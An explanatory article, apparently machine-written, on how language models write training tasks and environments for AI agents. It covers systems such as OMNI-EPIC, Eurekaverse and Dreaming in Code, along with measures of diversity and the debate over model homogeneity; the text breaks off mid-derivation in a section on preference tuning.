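# Homogeneity of tasks and training environments written by language models

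## What are model-written tasks, and when are they too alike?

Model-written tasks are exercises that a language model writes for training AI agents. The model usually also writes the code for the simulated world where the agent attempts them. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. An agent is a program that takes actions, such as steering a robot or operating a web browser. Developers have used language models to write these tasks since about 2023, and by 2026 a single project could produce a thousand simulated worlds.

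A set of model-written tasks is homogeneous to the degree that the tasks are more alike than the request or purpose requires. If a developer asks for twenty tasks about crossing bridges, all twenty should include a bridge, but they are too alike if every crossing also runs from left to right. As Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), texts are homogeneous only relative to some reference set, so a similarity score alone is weak evidence of homogeneity.

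### How an agent learns from an environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that depends on what it did. Its policy sets the probability of each possible next action, given what has happened so far. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt from a starting state to an end). Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In many current systems the policy is itself a language model, and its actions are pieces of text such as a command or a call to a tool. In the basic form of the method, designers can express what they want only through the reward and the choice of situations in which the agent can earn it.

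An environment specification is the text or code that fixes those situations by setting the starting state, the rules, the reward, and when an episode ends. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes specifications in Python. One example, written as four functions, is for a robot that has to cross a bridge with moving segments.

- `reset` puts the robot at the start of the bridge and each segment in its initial position.
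- `step` moves the world forward by one tick: it applies the robot's action, shifts the segments and works out the physics.
- `reward` returns a number that reflects the robot's progress across the bridge.
- `terminated` ends the episode when the robot falls off.

The request for a bridge leaves most of this open, including the colour of the platforms and the direction of the bridge, so the generator (the language model together with its prompts, examples and filters) has to supply these details. Properties like these, which are not part of what the designer wants, are incidental features. If the generator fills in the details the same way every time, all the bridges will have the same incidental features.

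Two tasks can also have the same environment but different rewards. In another example from Faldor and colleagues, a robot earns reward for kicking a ball into a moving target. A second task uses the same ball and target, and penalises the robot for touching the target.

### Why developers turned to language models

An agent could in principle learn in the real world. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the obstacles: cost, danger, private data, and the impossibility of running the same real situation twice. Its example is a self-driving system that learns on public roads. Hand-built simulators remove the danger, but people have to write each one, and each covers few situations. *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that fixed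 collections of worked examples also depend on human annotators, who produce them slowly and expensively, and that such examples cannot take an agent beyond what people already know.

An intermediate solution was to vary the parameters of a hand-built world. For example, a designer wrote an obstacle course once, and a program set the size and type of the obstacles. The program could produce unlimited courses, but only obstacle courses. Faldor and colleagues tried to remove that limit with a generator that writes code. Such a generator can in principle produce any world that a computer can simulate, although in their experiments it wrote for a single physics simulator.

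Generated code is also cheap. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 10,000 tasks in 1,000 environments, each a working program backed by a database. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He, Chen and colleagues ran this pipeline and several others under common conditions and put its cost at about four dollars per environment. Generators that only add tasks to existing environments cost them 15 to 21 cents per task.

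Faldor and colleagues recognised from the start that this new freedom brought a difficulty. A space that contains every possible world also contains countless trivial variants, such as kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions, so something has to choose among them. Anyone could see the limits of variety in a parameter-varied world by reading the designer's list of parameters, but no such list exists for model-written worlds, where the limits depend on what the language model tends to write.

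### Four levels of likeness

Two tasks can resemble each other at four levels, and a set may be varied at one level and monotonous at the next.

| Level at which the tasks differ | Bridge tasks | Software-repair tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Cross the bridge" and "get to the far bank by the bridge" | One bug report in two phrasings |
| Content | The same bridge, with its segments starting elsewhere | Another bug report on the same code repository |
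| Structure | The same setting, but segments now sink under the robot's weight | The same repository, with a test program that reports results in another format |
| World | A kitchen in place of the bridge | A repository that the agent has never met |

Wording, including the cover story, is the easiest level to vary and probably the least useful. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions two mathematics problems, one about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels, that call for nearly the same reasoning. To catch such pairs, it has a model translate every question into a short program with anonymous variables, and then compares the programs.

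The other three levels follow He and colleagues, who count two generated environments as one if they have the same structural signature, even if their starting states differ. They compute the signature from the tools an agent can call, the form of the data the environment stores, how each call changes that data and what the agent sees in return, and the interface of the program that checks success.

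In the domain of mathematics and coding, this rule reduced 2,048 raw outputs to 256 environments. The ratio is exactly eight to one in all four domains for which He and colleagues give it, so it probably reflects how they sized their pools rather than a natural rate of repetition. Of the 256 environments, 94 differ in their tools, 88 in the form of their stored data, and 74 only in how the environment responds to a call. Even an accurate count of environments can be a poor measure of the number of worlds. All 256 are versions of a single world, a server that runs Python code, and the same researchers' 128 software-repair environments come from 11 repositories.

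The scheme's levels describe how much of the setting is new, but not how much the right behaviour differs between tasks. This limit will matter for the question of goals. He and colleagues count a new problem as a change of content as long as the tools, rules and form of checking stay the same. On that reading, the two ball tasks would probably share a signature, although one rewards the contact that the other punishes.

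### Where the repetition occurs

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 70 language models, distinguishes repetition within one model from homogeneity across models. A model is repetitive if it gives similar answers each time it receives the same request, while homogeneity across models means that different models independently give similar answers. A developer can respond to a repetitive model by drawing tasks from several models, but this helps only to the extent that the models differ.

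Repetition can also build up within one run, as a generator produces task after task. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports on 15 long simulations in which language models interacted without a fixed task. Their exchanges narrowed in meaning even as their vocabulary kept growing, and were less varied than human Reddit discussions of the same topics and length. The models were conversing rather than writing tasks, so the result shows only that this pattern exists, not that it occurs in task-writing.

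A closer case is R-Zero, in which one model writes questions for another to solve. The question-writer loses reward when a question resembles others in the same batch, but not when it resembles questions from earlier batches. In *R-Diverse*, Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell steadily during training while the questions grew more similar to those of earlier rounds. A developer who watched only the penalty would have concluded that variety was improving.

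### Two ways to put a number on it

The most common measures use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. He et al. count two task descriptions as distinct only if their similarity is below 0.85. To describe a whole set, researchers usually average the similarity over all pairs.

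A high similarity score can reflect a shared topic rather than a repeated idea. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity of answers from 43 language models to open-ended requests. The median was about 0.11 for answers to different requests, but 0.70 to 0.72 for answers to the same request that expressed plainly different ideas. A mean of 0.7 among bridge tasks might therefore show only that all of them are bridge tasks. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, also compared 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. Several outperformed the mean over pairs, the most widely used measure.

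The effective number of kinds starts from categories instead. Sort the tasks into kinds and write pᵢ for the share of kind i. The Shannon entropy of the shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and the effective number is e raised to the power H. If n kinds are equally common, H is ln n and the effective number is exactly n, so one can read the result as a count: it gives the number of equally common kinds that would be as varied as the set at hand.

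If a generator writes four kinds of task, with shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent, the common kind contributes −0.85 × ln 0.85, or about 0.14, to the entropy. Each rare kind contributes −0.05 × ln 0.05, or about 0.15. The total is about 0.59, so the effective number of kinds is e to the power 0.59, or about 1.8. Real outputs can be similarly concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, and among the 617 answers that settled on one comparison, 85.1 percent compared time to a river, and the effective number was 1.86.

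The figure should be reported with the share of the largest kind, because a set of two kinds in a ratio of about 73 to 27 also gives 1.8 but calls for a different remedy. In the first set, the generator already produces three rare kinds, which a developer could ask for more often. The second set has no rare kinds to ask for. The result also depends on how the tasks are sorted, since the 256 mathematics and coding environments count as 256 kinds by signature but one kind by world.

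Su and colleagues divide diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another). The effective number combines variety and balance but leaves out disparity, so four types of bridge score the same as a bridge, a kitchen, a maze and a spreadsheet. *The Vendi Score* (2022) extends the effective number to include disparity. It takes a table of the similarities between all n items, divides it by n, and computes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Two items with nothing in common then count as 2, two with a similarity of 0.7 as about 1.5, and two identical items as 1.

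### From narrow tasks to wrong goals

Besides wasting effort, tasks that are too alike might teach an agent the wrong goal. A proxy goal is a goal other than the intended one that earns nearly the same reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the proxy goal.

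Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still competently reached the end but generally ignored the coin. A program had generated the levels with many different layouts, but this variety did not prevent the failure. The training set lacked levels with the coin in another place, which would have differed only in content. A pool of tasks could therefore have many structures and worlds and still lack the one variation that separates the intended goal from the proxy.

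There are two claims to test. The first is that language models write narrow tasks, meaning tasks less varied than agents need for training. Researchers can check this by examining the tasks, though the survey by Li and colleagues describes how to evaluate diversity in generated environments as under-researched, unlike how to check their correctness. The second claim is that this narrowness can misdirect an agent's goal by tying reward so closely to an incidental feature that the agent learns to pursue the feature. Testing this requires a trained agent, as well as a situation where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the feature call for different actions. A lower score in that situation would not be enough evidence, because the agent might simply lack the skill to succeed.

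## How do these systems get a language model to write tasks?

Developers prompt a language model to write tasks, discard the outputs that fail some check, and train an agent on the rest. Systems differ mainly in how much of the task the model writes, which ranges from nothing to a complete environment specification. They also differ in what the developers hold fixed, which in most systems is some combination of starting tasks, worked examples in the prompt, a simulator and a rule for discarding outputs. Each of these can make the resulting tasks alike.

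### Choosing tasks and naming them

In the simplest arrangement, the model chooses tasks from an existing pool instead of writing new ones. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 1,128 tasks for *OMNI* in Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft. They considered 15 of them interesting. Another 90 were dull repeats, such as collecting the same material several times, and 1,023 were far too hard for the agent.

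OMNI chooses what the agent practises next based partly on learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. It measures this as the gap between a fast and a slow running average of the success rate, so a task scores highly while the agent is getting better at it or forgetting it. This steers training away from tasks that are too hard, but training can still favour dull ones, because an agent can go on improving at collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a language model predict which tasks people would find interesting, given a description of the game and a list of what the agent already did well. OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of any task the model doesn't pick as interesting by 0.001.

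If the 1,023 hard tasks showed no progress and the other 105 all showed the same amount, the penalty would cut the dull repeats' share of training from 86 percent (90 of 105) to 0.6 percent. People set up this pool, so OMNI cannot make the tasks in it more alike, but one model's predictions largely determine which ones the agent practises.

In *Voyager* (2023), GPT-4 proposes tasks for an agent playing Minecraft but doesn't modify the game. It receives information about the agent's state and progress, then describes the next task in words. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), this information includes the surrounding blocks and the agent's inventory. Given a second prompt, the model writes a JavaScript program for the task that controls the character through a fixed programming interface. Given a third, it checks the result. If the attempt fails, the feedback from the check is used in the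 next attempt. The system saves programs that pass in a skill library and retrieves them for related tasks.

A Voyager agent improves by adding to its library, whereas Zhang and colleagues say their own agents learn actions directly by interacting with the world. Voyager's loop doesn't train a policy on reward, so a narrow run of tasks would leave it with a narrow library rather than a proxy goal built into a policy. That narrowness would most likely come from the prompt that proposes tasks. According to *VoyagerVision*, this prompt concentrates on collecting the game's resources, from wood up to diamond.

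In GenSim (2023), the language model writes simulator code. According to Faldor and colleagues, GenSim generates simulated environments along with expert demonstrations, which an agent can imitate instead of searching for reward. *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the environments as varied, but all of them are for pick-and-place tasks, in which a robot arm lifts an object and sets it down elsewhere. Faldor and colleagues add that GenSim does not take the agent's earlier performance into account, so its tasks do not become harder as the agent improves.

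### OMNI-EPIC: from three seeds to a new task

OMNI-EPIC, the successor to OMNI, fixes much less in advance. The model writes the task, the world, the reward and the test for success, while Faldor and colleagues supply the robot, the simulator and a starting archive. An archive is a record of earlier tasks that a generator uses when it writes the next one. This one starts with three task descriptions, called seeds: cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, climb a flight of stairs, and kick a ball into a goal.

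The system starts each round by picking one archived task at random. It then retrieves the tasks with the highest embedding similarity to it, up to five that agents have learned and up to five that they have failed to learn. It gives these tasks and their code to the language model Claude 3 Opus and prompts it to write a new task that is learnable and interesting. The prompt explains "interesting" as novel, useful, creative or surprising. It also rules out mazes and any task that requires the robot to grasp or carry an object.

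The retrieval step favours likeness on purpose, because Faldor and colleagues want each task to build on skills that agents already have. Their short tests support the choice as far as learning goes:

- In the standard run, agents learned 16 tasks.
- When the examples came from the whole archive at random, agents learned 5.
- When the prompt left out failed tasks, agents learned 7, and the generator wrote tasks similar to ones that had already failed.
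- When the prompt did not ask for learnable tasks, agents learned none. That prompt also asked for rich worlds with many objects, however, so two things changed at once.

Each of these figures comes from a single run, so only the large differences mean much.

Faldor and colleagues also set the model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. The same prompt should therefore produce nearly the same task every time, so variety has to come from what the retrieval step puts into the prompt. The researchers think it is possible but unlikely that the generator will keep proposing types of task that the system rejects as too similar to earlier ones. They expect randomness in task generation to prevent this, but at temperature 0 most of that randomness is in the draw from the archive.

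Repeated runs from the same three seeds produced markedly different tasks, so the seeds do not determine the outcome. Faldor and colleagues infer that the seeds have little influence, but every run used the same seeds, so the comparison cannot show what other seeds would have led to.

They also report that moving platforms, buttons and levers appeared in the generated tasks although the seeds had no moving objects. But besides the seeds, the prompt has a place for worked examples of environment code, and the published examples include a boat that moves when the robot presses a button and a door that opens when the robot touches a lever. One of the generated tasks has a drawbridge that comes down when the robot touches a button or lever, which is new compared with the seeds but a modest variation on the worked examples.

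### From a description to working code

A second call to Claude 3 Opus turns the description into a Python environment, again with five worked examples in the prompt. The physics simulator is always PyBullet. In the main experiments, the robot is always a model of R2D2 with six actions: wait, drive forward or backward, turn either way, and jump. If the code does not run, the system sends the error message back to the model, and it drops the task after five failed repairs. This filter keeps the environments the model can program correctly, which may well be the ones closest to the examples.

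Some incidental features of the worked examples recur in the tasks the model writes. In the worked example of a bridge, the far platform lies 30 metres from the start along the x axis, and both platforms are light grey. One published run contains a crossing over lava, a crossing between moving obstacles, and the drawbridge. In all three, the far platform is the same shade of grey as in the example and lies in the same direction along the x axis, at 20 or 25 metres. Each task also rewards the robot for getting closer to that platform. Other tasks in the run do not follow this pattern, such as two that place a cube and its target at random. The code alone cannot show whether the worked examples caused the similarities, since the model might have made the same choices without them.

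These details could affect what an agent learns, because the robot receives camera images as well as the positions of its joints. Faldor and colleagues say that an agent trained with one set of colours may do badly in a world that differs only in colour.

A task's description can also include differences that its code leaves out. In one generated task, the robot has to sort bricks, metal and wood on a construction site into three bins, which are labelled in the description. In the code, the bins are identical dark grey boxes that never move, so the only clue to what belongs in each is its position. No agent trained on this task, because it comes from a 200-round run in which Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and counted every task as learned, to see how far the generator would go. The task still shows why a count of varied descriptions may overstate how varied the environments are.

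### Judging, training and checking success

Before any training, another model, GPT-4o, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interesting. Faldor and colleagues give two reasons for this check: the task writer sees only a small part of the archive, and evaluating a solution is often easier for models than producing one. The test is lenient because a task needs to meet only one of several conditions, so a near copy of an old task can pass if it is useful or fun to watch. In the main run with training, GPT-4o rejected 1 of 23 tasks.

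The same run contains two tasks in which the robot pushes a two-metre cube into a round target zone on a 50-metre square. They differ in little more than where the robot starts and whether the episode ends when the robot succeeds. The second may be a revision of the first, since the system sends failed tasks back to the model for changes.

A stricter judge would remove such pairs, but it might also remove tasks that an agent needs. In the CoinRun experiment of Langosco and colleagues, the training set lacked levels with the coin in another place. A judge that selects for novelty could easily reject such a level as a minor variant of the last one. Faldor and colleagues did not test for this, and the judge's instructions do not cover goals that an agent might confuse.

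Unlike most of the other systems, OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for each task. Each new agent starts from the policy that mastered the most similar earlier task and trains for two million more steps. In runs of 25 tasks, starting from an earlier policy raised the median share of tasks learned from 36.8 to 63.2 percent. But apart from the training it inherits, each agent practises in only one environment, so a varied archive does not give any single agent varied training. Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that their agents generalise across tasks, and they leave training one agent on all the environments to future work.

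Finally, along with the environment, the model writes a function that checks whether the agent succeeded. This function is separate from the reward, so the agent does not learn from it. When 50 people watched videos of the robot's attempts, their judgments of success matched the function's output in 72.7 percent of cases.

The code suggests that a task's description and the function that checks for success may not match. In the first of the cube tasks, the description requires the cube to be entirely inside the zone, but the function checks only whether the centre of the cube is inside, so a cube that sticks out over the edge would count as a success. Such errors can affect later tasks, because the archive then lists the task as learned and the generator may use it as a model for new ones.

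### Eurekaverse: evolving an obstacle course

OMNI-EPIC looks for ever more kinds of task. Eurekaverse, by Liang and colleagues, has the narrower purpose of teaching a four-legged robot to cross obstacle courses it has never seen. GPT-4o writes only the terrain, as a Python function that returns a grid of ground heights and the positions of eight goals the robot must reach in order. The robot, the reward, the starting point and the size of the course (12 by 4 metres) stay the same. Each point of the grid has a single height, so the terrain cannot include tunnels or overhangs.

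To generate the first set of courses, Liang and colleagues give the model one worked example, a row of platforms across a pit, and ask for something different. They run this prompt many times at a temperature above 0, so the variety in the first round depends on randomness in the model's choice of words. Eight copies of the robot's policy then train in parallel, each on ten of the resulting programs at ten levels of difficulty.

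After training, the system tests all eight policies on every course generated so far and picks the best policy. The language model then rewrites each course that trained this policy, once for each of the next round's training runs, so the 80 or so courses in a new round derive from about ten. To guard against a bad choice, the system has a one-in-four chance of continuing from the second-best policy instead.

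Each prompt to rewrite a course includes figures on the robot's performance, short descriptions of earlier courses, and a request not to repeat those courses. The model should make the course harder if the robot reached more than 80 percent of the goals and easier if it reached less than 20 percent. Otherwise, the model should keep the difficulty the same and change the obstacles.

Liang and colleagues published the worked examples and one of the model's outputs. In the first example, a loop builds six platforms and puts a goal on each, under the comment "Put goal in the center of the platform". The second example, which shows the model how to rewrite a course, replaces most of the platforms with ramps and puts a goal in the centre of each ramp. The published output is a chain of ramps that go up and down, with goals also in the centre.

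The output also matches the first example in smaller ways. In both, the first goal lies half a metre before the end of the flat starting area, and the obstacles shift randomly by up to 10 centimetres lengthwise and 40 centimetres sideways. Liang and colleagues call the layout distinctly different from earlier terrains, which is fair for the obstacles, but the rule that places the goals has not changed.

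Some of the repetition within a course is deliberate, so it doesn't count as homogeneity. The prompt instructs the model to make each course test one particular skill, for instance by repeating one type of obstacle, and to leave other skills to other courses. But the examples are the only part of the prompt that suggests putting goals in the centre of every obstacle.

The robot has little need to learn this regularity, because its policy receives a heading command that points to the next goal, along with the shape of the ground. It earns reward for following that heading at the commanded speed. A robot that had to find its goals by sight could do well in training by moving toward the middle of each platform.

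Eurekaverse checks that a course works but does not judge whether it is interesting. A course must run as code, stay below three metres in height, and have a height difference between goals of no more than 0.8 metres, twice the robot's standing height. More than half of the model's courses pass. The system also repairs common faults by moving goals back inside the course, flattening the starting area and widening thin obstacles, which makes faulty courses more like the standard layout.

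Unlike OMNI-EPIC, Eurekaverse carries its policy from round to round, so the final robot has trained on many courses. On 20 test courses that the model had not seen, the robot reached nearly two more goals than one trained on courses people designed.

### Dreaming in Code: stepping stones to one game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses generated levels to prepare an agent for an existing target environment, Craftax, a game of survival, crafting and combat in which an agent needs early skills to reach later floors. The generated levels are meant to fill the gaps between what the agent can do and what the game requires.

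An open-weight language model, Qwen3-235B, writes each level as a Python program for the fixed engine of the game Craftax. The program can arrange the starting world, fill the player's inventory, and change listed parameters, such as how often monsters appear or how fast hunger grows. It also names one or more of the game's achievements as the goal. It cannot add new mechanics, so the game limits how varied the levels can be.

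The archive starts with four seed levels: collect coal, defeat a zombie, make a wooden pickaxe, and meet the needs for food, water and sleep. All four start the player on the top floor, with three cows four to eight tiles away. The cows are incidental except in the last level, where the player has to eat one.

The recipe differs from that of OMNI-EPIC above all in how the system picks the task to build on. Earlier methods for choosing training levels often looked for high regret, which is the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return that the agent gets. In a complex game nobody knows the best possible return, so these methods relied on rough estimates. Mitsides and colleagues use learnability instead. If the agent succeeds in a level with probability p, the learnability of that level is

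p(1 − p)

The score is 0 for a level the agent never solves or always solves, and peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time.

A level can become a parent only if the agent succeeds in it at least half the time and has a success rate below 25 percent on each of its existing offspring. The system draws a parent from the eligible levels with probability proportional to learnability. A level with a 50 percent success rate is 2.8 times as likely to be drawn as one with a 90 percent success rate, because their learnability values are 0.25 and 0.09. Once the agent's success rate on any offspring reaches 25 percent, the parent is no longer eligible, which keeps a single successful line of levels from crowding out the others.

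The model then writes a description of a new level and, in a second step, its code. Its prompt includes the parent level, the agent's success rates in that level and in the real game, and an instruction to make only one primary change, such as adding a new requirement or removing some help. A child level therefore resembles its parent by design. The system increases this resemblance by retrieving the worked examples most similar to the parent for the coding step.

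The system checks each program only by running it briefly, with no second model to judge whether it is interesting. It drops the programs that fail, about 40 percent, without trying to repair them, and uses archived levels in their place.

Mitsides and colleagues also had to get the agent to pursue each level's goal. Craftax gives small rewards for many easy things, such as eating or gathering wood. Without a further reward, they explain, the agent collects these and ignores the goal, and the system would then mistake a neglected level for one that is too hard. They therefore added a bonus for completing the goal, set to at least twice the agent's average return in the real game, and included a code for the current goal in the agent's input. This neglect is not goal misgeneralization, since the agent was pursuing what it was rewarded for.

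In every update, a fixed 20 percent of the agent's experience comes from the real game. When new levels are available, normally every second round, they supply 53 percent and archived levels supply the remaining 27 percent. In the other rounds, archived levels supply the full 80 percent. The fixed share is meant to keep the agent's training close to the target, and it also provides the success rates that go into the prompt.

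This share is a useful safeguard against homogeneity. If all the generated levels had cows near the start, a fifth of the agent's experience would still come from worlds that the language model did not influence. But the safeguard requires access to the target environment, and OMNI-EPIC has no such target. Mitsides and colleagues did not vary the share in their experiments, so they did not measure its effect.

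After two billion steps, the agent reached a mean return of 48.55 in unseen worlds, compared with 41.59 for the strongest alternative. When the prompt left out the parent level and the agent's results, the return fell to 41.12, so the generated levels helped only when the prompt included this feedback. When parents were chosen at random, the return was 46.44, but the agent almost never won the later fights. These comparisons show how well the levels suited the agent but don't measure how similar the levels were to each other.

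A known weakness of learnability is that it gives the highest possible score to a level where the agent succeeds about half the time by luck, even though there is nothing to learn. Learning progress, the measure used in OMNI, would be close to zero on such a level because the success rate does not change. Mitsides and colleagues suggest combining the two measures.

### The systems compared

| System | What the model generates | What stays fixed | How the system seeks novelty | How the agent learns |
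|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI | Nothing; it chooses from a pool | The pool and the game | The model predicts which tasks people would find interesting | Reinforcement learning, with the task as an input |
| Voyager | Task descriptions, and programs that carry them out | Minecraft, the control interface, a focus on resources | The prompt includes the agent's state and progress | It stores working programs in a library |
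| GenSim | Simulated environments and demonstrations | The pick-and-place setting | Varied environments, whatever the agent's earlier results | From expert demonstrations |
| OMNI-EPIC | Task, world, reward and success test | Three seeds, five worked examples, PyBullet, the robot | Similar archived tasks in the prompt, then a second model as judge | Reinforcement learning, one specialist per task |
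| Eurekaverse | Terrain and goal positions | Course size, reward, robot, worked examples | Repeated sampling, then rewrites of the courses that trained the best policy | Reinforcement learning, with the best policy carried forward |
| Dreaming in Code | Starting state, rule settings and goal | The Craftax engine, four seeds, the list of settings | One main change to a parent chosen by learnability | Reinforcement learning, one agent, 20% of it in the real game |

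## Do language models repeat themselves when asked for something new, and why?

Language models repeat themselves on open requests. Typically one answer accounts for most of the responses, and many alternatives share the rest. This is mode collapse, the tendency of a model to put most of its probability on a few typical outputs when many would do. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades when sent the request "Name a shade of blue" 100 times. A version retrained for variety gave 40, so the original model was probably not limited by its vocabulary.

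A language model that repeats itself when asked for something new would give the tasks and training environments it writes the same incidental features. But most of the evidence comes from metaphors, slogans, stories and poems, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues published the best-known measurements in October 2025. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from the logs of a public chatbot and chose 100 for testing. They drew 50 answers to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1.0, and reported detailed results for 25 models. For every combination of model and request, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases and 0.9 in 44 percent. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

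Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to describe a phone case.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight different models. If each model had its own way of answering, they would all have come from one.

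The study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. According to the paper, the answers of all 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

### What the critique disputes

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged these results, mainly because answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline. As a stricter baseline, they used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Even these pairs have a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceed 0.8, depending on how the ideas were separated.

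Some of the effect remains after this comparison. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of the pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline may be too strict, because Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on answers written by models, and any style that models share would raise it.

Measuring how much narrower models are than human writers requires answers from people, and neither team has a usable set. People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that does it constantly might be reproducing its sources faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

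The count of eight models has a similar problem, because nobody knows what count 25 varied writers would produce. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 random answers would come from about 22 of the 25. The observed eight is well below that, but also well above the minimum of one.

The claim that answers form two clusters held up worst. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers about time from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. They found 37 different comparisons, with a river in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. In data that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the models they tested, the river's share was 90.2 percent and the weaver's was 3.3 percent. Both sets have one dominant comparison and many rare ones. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, because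 it produced the least variety within a single model of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed in advance.

The count of 37 comparisons overstates how readily models produce rare answers, because 26 of them appeared only in responses that listed several metaphors. A system that asks for one task at a time would seldom get these ideas.

The two teams also disagreed about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called min-p, which is meant to increase variety, and found that most of the similarity remained. They concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that no one had shown that min-p increases variety, and instead tested five changes to the wording of the request. In one, they told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something different.

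All five rewordings asking for novelty made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. The experiment did not test the quality of the new answers.

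By October 2026, Jiang and colleagues had softened their text. They now call the comparison with unrelated requests a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline", and the main figure's caption describes "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional projection of the data. They also accept that methods applied after training are an important part of the solution, but still argue that users should not have to depend on them.

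On either reading, a model's repeated answers to one request are very similar on average. Schaeffer and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.805 within their newer models, close to the original result. They also agree that one idea can dominate, as the river does. The open questions are how far models differ from people and how much of the similarity comes simply from answering the same request.

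### A million poems

A much larger experiment shows the same pattern, and also shows that models differ in what they repeat. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a request for every combination. Sixteen open-weight models then answered the requests, producing over 1.1 million poems. Because the requests came from many models, no single wording could account for the repetition.

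Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. Other repetitions were specific to one model family. Gemma 3 used "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of its poems, depending on the model's size, while no other model used it in more than 2 percent. About one in six poems by the Ministral models opened with "in twilight's hush". So a developer who combined several families would avoid only some of the repetition.

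The models also rhymed many different words but relied heavily on a small share of their rhyming pairs. Even under the strictest count, each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, yet the most common 1 percent of its pairs made up between 31 and 50 percent of all its rhymes. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the most common 1 percent made up 12 percent.

Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge that this human baseline is rough. Published poets wrote the human poems, and the collection has a different mix of forms and topics. Its small size probably also exaggerates the gap. A larger collection contains more rhymes that occur only once or twice, so its top 1 percent includes more pairs and tends to cover a larger share of the total.

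### How a preference for familiar text sharpens a model

Developers train a chat model in stages. They first pretrain it on a large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train the base model on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and usually tune it further on preferences, which are judgments about which of two answers is better.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different team from the one behind OMNI, trace part of mode collapse to these judgments. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward this quality, the reward r for an answer y to a request x has two parts:

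r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's actual usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to the answer, used as a proxy for how typical it is, and α is the weight raters give to typicality.

Preference tuning tries to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started. In a common version, it looks for the policy π that maximises

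E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets how heavily such movement counts. The best possible policy has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

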